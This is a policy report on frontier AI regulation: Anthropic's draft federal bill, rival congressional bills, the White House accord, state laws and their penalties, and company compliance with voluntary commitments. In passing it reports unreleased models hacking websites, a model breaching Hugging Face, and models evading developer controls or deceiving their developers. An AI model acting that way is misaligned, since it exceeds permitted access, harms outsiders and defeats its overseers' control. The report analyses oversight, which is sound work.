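1. The Commerce Department finds a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
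2. The department writes its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator has found.
3. It asks a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and considers the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Anthropic's draft uses SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk as a test for when a court may act, and also requires that the risk be imminent. If an evaluator found that a model could help a small group make a pathogen, but nobody knew of a group that was trying, the danger might be large enough, but a judge could reasonably decide that it was not imminent.

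Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal department, agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. The draft could have prevented such an order.

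In its June framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even such a regime, it said, should override state law only for specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also said courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

The October draft does not meet those conditions. In June, Anthropic wanted published standards for evaluators and suggested licensing the evaluators. Under the draft, they certify themselves, and the Commerce Department can never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The framework's main option also let an agency seek a remedy when an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, without having to show that the risk was imminent. The draft's requirement to go to court was already among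 the framework's options.

### Criticism, and Anthropic's reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had joined Dean Ball in arguing for regulating companies by their research spending, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it would protect people less than existing law does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared government action against itself more than the government's ability to control everyone. He also objected to the timing. A summer of AI security incidents had made stronger laws easier to pass, yet in October Anthropic was offering weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act.

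Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for proposing a bill at all, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. He liked its rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that evaluators work for a developer continuously. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules. He warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

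Bullock also offered the best defence of the weak shutdown power, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger power. The suspension of Fable 5 in June makes this a serious argument, but the argument does not justify every obstacle in the draft. Anthropic's own framework had suggested a compromise in which a temporary order takes effect at once and lapses unless a court upholds it, and Mowshowitz wants much the same thing. Distrust of the president also does not explain why the draft stops the states from acting.

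Anthropic's Anthony Cimino conceded most on preemption. Hashim reports that he called the draft's preemption language "not precise enough". Cimino promised a revision clarifying that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also said a company might include preemption even if it would prefer not to, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that does not limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

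Cimino pointed out that federal law also overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These are weak precedents for Anthropic's draft, because in both fields a federal agency must license the plant or approve the device before anyone can use it. The draft would take power from the states without giving a federal agency comparable authority.

Cimino defended the court's role more firmly. He said a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but the standard must not be so high that nobody can use the power. He added that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If so, the ban on suspensions by other agencies may be narrower than it looks, and it might not have prevented an order like the one against Fable 5.

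Mowshowitz also pointed to additions made since June. A court could halt a model that a company was using only internally, which he welcomed as a big improvement. Developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. OpenAI would probably have had to report its breach of Hugging Face, but the breach did too little damage to meet the test for a suspension.

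### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has tried to get a national standard without waiting for Congress. Its "reverse federalism" strategy relies on states copying a law that the company can accept, as New York and Illinois largely did with California's.

The method gives a company much of what a federal ceiling would. The company can comply with several states' laws at once, and the next legislature can copy a bill that other governors have already signed. OpenAI, which supports federal preemption, can pursue both. If Congress later adopts the states' common standard as a ceiling, developers will face few new costs.

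However, no state has to follow the standard. Anthropic's ratchet strategy depends on the same copying, so Massachusetts could become a model for others just as Illinois did. California could go much further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency. They would also require kill switches that a company's own AI systems cannot disable, and let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI.

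If legislators adopted that plan, California's law would no longer be the moderate model that OpenAI helped spread. OpenAI would have to ask other states not to copy it, or ask Congress to override it. Anthropic's October draft would also have blocked California's emergency power. Cimino's promised revision might preserve the kill switches, but he did not say that states could order a shutdown themselves.

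### Three bills that keep stronger state laws

In September ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to set binding standards and let states go further. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would also set minimum standards that states could exceed.

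All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares the bills with the two earlier texts.

| Bill | Main duties | Who could stop a model | State laws | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Commerce Department | No new state duties in three areas | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
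| Anthropic's draft | Testing, disclosure, independent evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Frontier safety laws displaced | Not introduced; revision promised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent bodies, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Stronger laws survive | Summary published November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, based on independent evaluation | Commerce Department, including by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive | Announced for introduction December 3 |
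| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

The three bills differ in how they would treat a model that could help a small group make a pathogen. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model without approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test it before the company used it, even internally, and it would have to meet the government's standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no such standards, so the outcome would depend largely on whether officials chose to block the model.

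The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the bill's weakness is that most other measures would begin only 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

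A floor also leaves courts or regulators to decide which state laws are stronger. A state might require evaluations three times a year but give evaluators less access than federal law does. That law would be stronger only if frequency matters more than access, and a developer that disliked it would have good reason to sue.

### Where the companies stand

None of the large developers appears to have endorsed or opposed any of the three latest bills by name. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes none of them among the supporters of the original FRONTIER Act. Their other statements offer some clues about their positions.

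- **Anthropic.** Its October draft resembled the original FRONTIER Act, but Amodei's essay of November 30 is closer to the SAFE AI Act. Both would put evaluators inside companies and leave stricter state laws in force, and both address the use of AI to build stronger AI. Amodei would let licensed private bodies do the mandatory testing, while the SAFE AI Act gives that job to the government.
- **OpenAI.** Its June blueprint relies on private assessors. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers to examine, the government could do the work faster and more independently. The blueprint also backs liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption, but does not work out a legal standard. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.
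- **Google and Meta.** Both have supported federal preemption, and CCIA is still campaigning for a single national rulebook. A floor would not provide one, because states could keep adding duties.
- **xAI.** Its lawsuit against Colorado concerned a different kind of law, so it is a poor guide to what the company thinks of these bills.

Six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's draft, Amodei reversed the draft's approach to state law in an essay. Criticism of the draft and the midterm elections may both have helped change the company's mind. The elections made a federal ceiling much less likely, so Anthropic could support a floor without giving up much that it had a realistic chance of getting.

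### Prospects in Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 5. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Instead, Trahan is rewriting the bill without his formal support, though the two are still talking. Maloy, a co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, is the only Republican publicly backing any of the three latest proposals.

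Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a bill that set a ceiling, meaning one that barred states from passing stricter rules. He is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would set a floor, or a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

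A Democratic Congress can refuse to preempt state laws, but it cannot easily impose strong federal duties over President Trump's objection. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. California does not need Trump's approval to act. Its legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to carry out Newsom's plan.

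## What can be enforced when a promise or a law is broken?

No federal frontier AI law is in force, so American developers' obligations come from their own promises, state laws and, for models they offer in Europe, the EU's AI Act. A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million for its first violation of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois, but it could owe $1.5 billion under the EU's act. It would owe nothing for breaking the White House accord, although it could violate consumer protection law if it misled customers about whether it had kept its commitments.

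### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023.

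Each signatory agreed to four layers of control, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
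2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor would check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A developer could therefore pass with weak controls if they worked as designed. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the accord a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

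The September text contained no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committee's first review of compliance is less firm, since the White House statement quoted by Reuters commits each company only to "aim" for a meeting by the end of January.

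Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all its deadlines before an auditor had examined any models. The sequence is also odd, because an auditor might arrive a month before the company had settled the standards for the audit.

The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and keeping that promise may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A signatory that skipped the meetings would avoid such a suit over them and face no penalty under the accord.

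In October, after accusing Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems, the administration's task force followed the accord with an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Unless a statute or regulation backs the mandate, it has about as much legal force as the accord, though it sounds stronger.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

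Federal consumer law applies to what companies tell customers about their promises. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC can enforce it without any AI legislation. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, and that it is important enough to affect their decisions about the product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that customers care about explicit claims and about safety.

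Deception law is much more effective against a company that hides a broken promise than against one that breaks it openly. Suppose a signatory advertises in January 2027 that an independent auditor checks its models, but it has hired no one. The FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is explicit, false and about safety. If the company had hired an auditor and ignored the findings, the FTC would first have to establish what customers understood by a promise of "robust" controls. If the company announced that it was leaving the accord, it would have abandoned its promise without misleading anyone about what it would do next.

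A company could also reply that ordinary customers never read its safety framework, let alone choose a chatbot because of it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company made the same claims in advertisements or sales documents.

A first offence usually results in an order to stop, often with years of outside assessments. The FTC can generally seek a fine only after a company has violated an order or one of the agency's rules. The maximum is then a little over $50,000 per violation, though a company can be fined for many violations. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook accepted an order without paying a fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, over charges that it had violated that order. That penalty was far larger than any of the state AI laws would allow for a single violation.

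### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed it on September 30. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue.

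Curi reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials makes sense if the agency is considering a deception case, because customers would have seen safety claims there. The FTC also plans to question top executives and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

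The FTC could use the ban on unfair practices, rather than rely on a broken promise, for several of the incidents behind the case. In these incidents, unreleased models hacked into websites, which could harm outsiders even if nobody had misled a customer. The FTC would have to show that consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

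As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It does not appear to have announced any charges by early December.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines. He therefore helped to arrange the accord's terms, and he could also sue a company for misleading customers about it. That might make the signatories take their promises more seriously, but it also leaves enforcement to the judgement of an administration that wants the accord to look like a success.

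States can act without the FTC. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Many state consumer laws allow a fine for a first offence, which fills part of the gap in the federal Act.

### How SB 53 binds a company to its own text

A case under consumer law requires that the company misled customers, but California's SB 53 makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a violation even if no customers were misled.

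The framework must describe how a large developer "approaches" ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The Act lets the developer decide what its approach to each topic will be.

Suppose Company P writes in its framework that it will run a biological weapons test on every new frontier model and will not release the model until an outside laboratory has checked the result. Company Q writes in its framework that it assesses biological risk by methods it judges appropriate and consults outside experts where useful. Both then release a model after a brief internal discussion and no test. The public faces the same risk from both models, but P has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from it. Q probably hasn't broken its own, if it can show that somebody made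 the judgement.

P might also escape by rewriting its framework. Companies have 30 days to publish a material change, and the California Legislature did not say that a change takes effect only on publication. If P deleted the test on March 1 and released its model on March 2, it could wait until March 31 to disclose the deletion. The attorney general could argue that the old text, still on P's website, had become a materially misleading statement. P could answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53.

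Legislators added that defence while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the same round of changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final Act does not require audits. An earlier version, which the Assembly also analysed, would have required them from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow.

### How California would learn of a breach

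Without audits, the attorney general has to rely on what companies publish and what insiders reveal. A large developer must report on the risk assessments it ran for each new model, so anyone who compares that report with the framework may notice a missing test. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The office must keep them confidential.

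Companies must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would usually fall outside the definition, unless it had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Starting in 2027, the office will publish yearly figures on incidents without naming companies.

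The main part of SB 53 that a private person can enforce is its protection for whistleblowers. The Act forbids a frontier developer to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage serious incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for a court order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

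SB 53 also sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that ignores its lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, because the Act's clause on civil penalties covers only large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalty clause covers much the same conduct as California's, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

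New York has also created a regulator. The Act that Governor Hochul first signed established an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The office was to register developers, charge them fees, write regulations and publish yearly reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows that the amended Act keeps sections on developer disclosure and rulemaking. If the office can use its rulemaking power to require more precise frameworks, a company like Q would have less room to be vague in New York than in California, where SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power.

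Illinois's SB 315 has the same penalties as New York's Act, and again only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report a critical incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

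The law's whistleblower protections and its duty to file a disclosure with the state begin on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that fails to file the disclosure can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

Illinois does the most to solve California's problem of detecting violations. According to Carahsoft's summary of the law, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, which also goes to the attorney general. Illinois prosecutors will therefore have an outsider's account of whether the company followed its framework, while California prosecutors may have to depend on a leak to find out.

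### The EU's Act and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if the developer's own framework is vague. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could start fining providers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

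The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under Article 101. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives anyone the power to stop a model. In June, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for the United States to have the power to block dangerous releases, CGTN reported.

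The duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code of Practice, which sets out ways to fulfil them. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it is complying, at least until the EU publishes formal technical standards, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, but it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

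This gives the Code more force than the White House accord, although both are voluntary. A signatory that abandons the Code must still satisfy the Commission and loses the easiest way to do so, while one that abandons the accord has no underlying federal duty to meet.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta signed none of the chapters, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet all the Act's duties that apply to it.

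### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

AB 1405 will create a state registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. They cannot audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably compromise their objectivity, and they cannot review their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the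 case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which must prove to the state that they know how to assess AI risks. Companies have a reason to hire one, because if somebody sues over harm that a model caused, the company's audit under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts have yet to decide what that means, but according to Mondaq, they may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

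An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably be a covered audit, because state law requires developers to follow their frameworks. An audit under the White House accord might not be covered if it examined only the controls the company promised the president. Either way, the accord's auditors will start work about two years before California's registration requirement applies.

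On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward several of the deadlines. The criteria for the credential must now be published by May 1, 2027. He also asked for advice on placing these organisations inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments. If the legislature made that verification compulsory, SB 53 would gain the outside check that legislators removed in 2025.

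### What a $50 billion company could owe

The table applies each maximum to an invented company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | None | 0% | Signed September 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | January 2027 |
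| SB 315 (Illinois) | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | Fines from August 2026 |

The company earns $1 million, the Californian penalty for one violation, in about ten and a half minutes, and $1.5 billion, the European maximum, in about eleven days. If it released a model a week early by skipping a promised test, and this raised that week's revenue by only 1%, it would gain $9.6 million, or about ten times the Californian penalty. California's attorney general would have to prove 1,500 separate violations for the penalties to reach the European maximum.

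The size of a penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not define a violation. Skipping one test on one model might be a single violation. If a court instead counted every day that a false statement stayed online, the total could reach $365 million in a year, or 0.73% of revenue. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 resolved this question by setting its penalty per day.

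California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million in computing to train, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. Such a cap rises with the developer's investment, while a flat cap matters less as the company grows.

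These are all maximum fines, and a court or the Commission could impose much less. A lawsuit by a state would also force the company to hand over documents and defend its safety record in public. For a company that sells to banks and governments, that may well be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

### What promises do better

The most obvious advantage of voluntary measures is speed. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors within about three months of signing. Illinois's audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, so if the companies keep their word, they will have auditors a year before any state requires them. Laws can also take effect quickly, as most of SB 53 did three months after Newsom signed it, but the legislature needed a second attempt after a veto.

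Promises can also cover things legislators left out. The accord covers models that hack into systems even if nobody is hurt, while for most incidents SB 53 requires a report only if someone is injured. Congress cannot preempt a promise, and under one a company can try a demanding new test without risking a penalty if the test proves unworkable.

Technical change is a reason for even a statute to leave some detail to companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology moves faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 takes this approach. It imposes a duty that only legislators can repeal, but a company can update the rules it writes under that duty in a day, and can weaken them in the process.

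| | Voluntary promise | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The company chooses, and can go further than any legislature would | The EU sets the duties; the three states set topics and let the company write the substance |
| Verification | The company hires its own checkers, who under the accord report to its board | Published reports and whistleblowers in California, yearly audits in Illinois from 2028, the Commission's own evaluations in the EU |
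| Revision | The company can change or drop it alone | The company can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons, but only legislators can remove the duty |
| Penalty | None for the breach itself; consumer law may apply if the company misleads customers | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation in the states, and up to 3% of turnover in the EU |
| Speed of change | Days or months, which helps when a new risk appears and also when a company wants to retreat | Months or years, which slows down both improvements and retreats |

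## Have AI companies done what they promised?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no legal penalty, so the public has to rely on the company to keep it. The largest developers have published evidence of doing most of what they promised the White House in 2023, while smaller signatories have published much less. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve of the 20 had published one by December 2025. It is much harder to find out whether companies test their models thoroughly or protect them from theft, because the companies mostly choose what to reveal.

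### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises and said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues.

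The July text applied only to generative models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under either text, a company could release a weaker model without testing it or reporting on it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gathered documents that each company had published by December 31, 2024, including research papers, model cards and product policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

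Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random to half the pairs would agree about half the time. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the White House never specified how much a company had to do to protect children.

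| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with governments and one another | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | To protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outsiders and staff | 3 | 23% |
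| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish each model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study safety, protect privacy and children, and give safety teams authority | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to educate workers and the public | 3 | 35% |

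The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Membership itself could count as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators, which explains at most 7 of the about 33 percentage points between the groups.

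The first seven signatories also scored higher on average than the eight that joined in September, at 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first.

The results for individual indicators are more revealing than the averages. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about their models with the government, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitment.

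The published version of the paper gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because it scores Palantir in two different ways. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models, and this produces the 22.9% average. The abstract counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which lowers the average to 17%. The lower figure is the better guide to how many companies showed that they protect their weights, since Palantir provided no evidence of whether it does.

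### What a score of 83% means

OpenAI's score means that its public documents satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, not that it kept 83% of its promises. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for an educational programme as for testing whether its model could help make a biological weapon.

A zero may also mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments did not require companies to publish how they kept them. This matters most for security, where secrecy can be sensible because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

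Scores can also overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can also describe a good procedure and then not follow it.

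Companies received points for indicators that did not apply to them. This is the main reason for the 92% average on watermarking. Eight of the 16 signatories had no models that made sound or images, and all eight received full marks. The other eight averaged about 84%. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed scores came from watermarking and security indicators that did not apply to it. Excluding indicators that did not apply would lower Palantir's score from 47% to 30% and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

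It is hard to tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies' conduct before and after signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed. A developer that already paid outsiders to find flaws in 2022 would earn the same point as one that began because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report within about six months, partly to show what they did differently. The White House accord of September 2026 still does not give outsiders such a report, because its auditors' findings go to each company's own board.

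*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Transformer review from the commitments' first anniversary, was harsher about how the companies had carried them out. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, paid for reports of some flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run the required tests of whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

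The two reviews disagree about OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who find flaws. Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with the models themselves, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. The point makes little difference to OpenAI's total, but the disagreement shows how much a yes-or-no score can depend on how a researcher reads a company's policy.

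### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, offer a clearer test. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They were to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in testing.

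Sixteen companies signed at first, and the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more had joined by February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted four later signatories and 12 published frameworks.

| | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | No framework on METR's list |
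|---|---|---|
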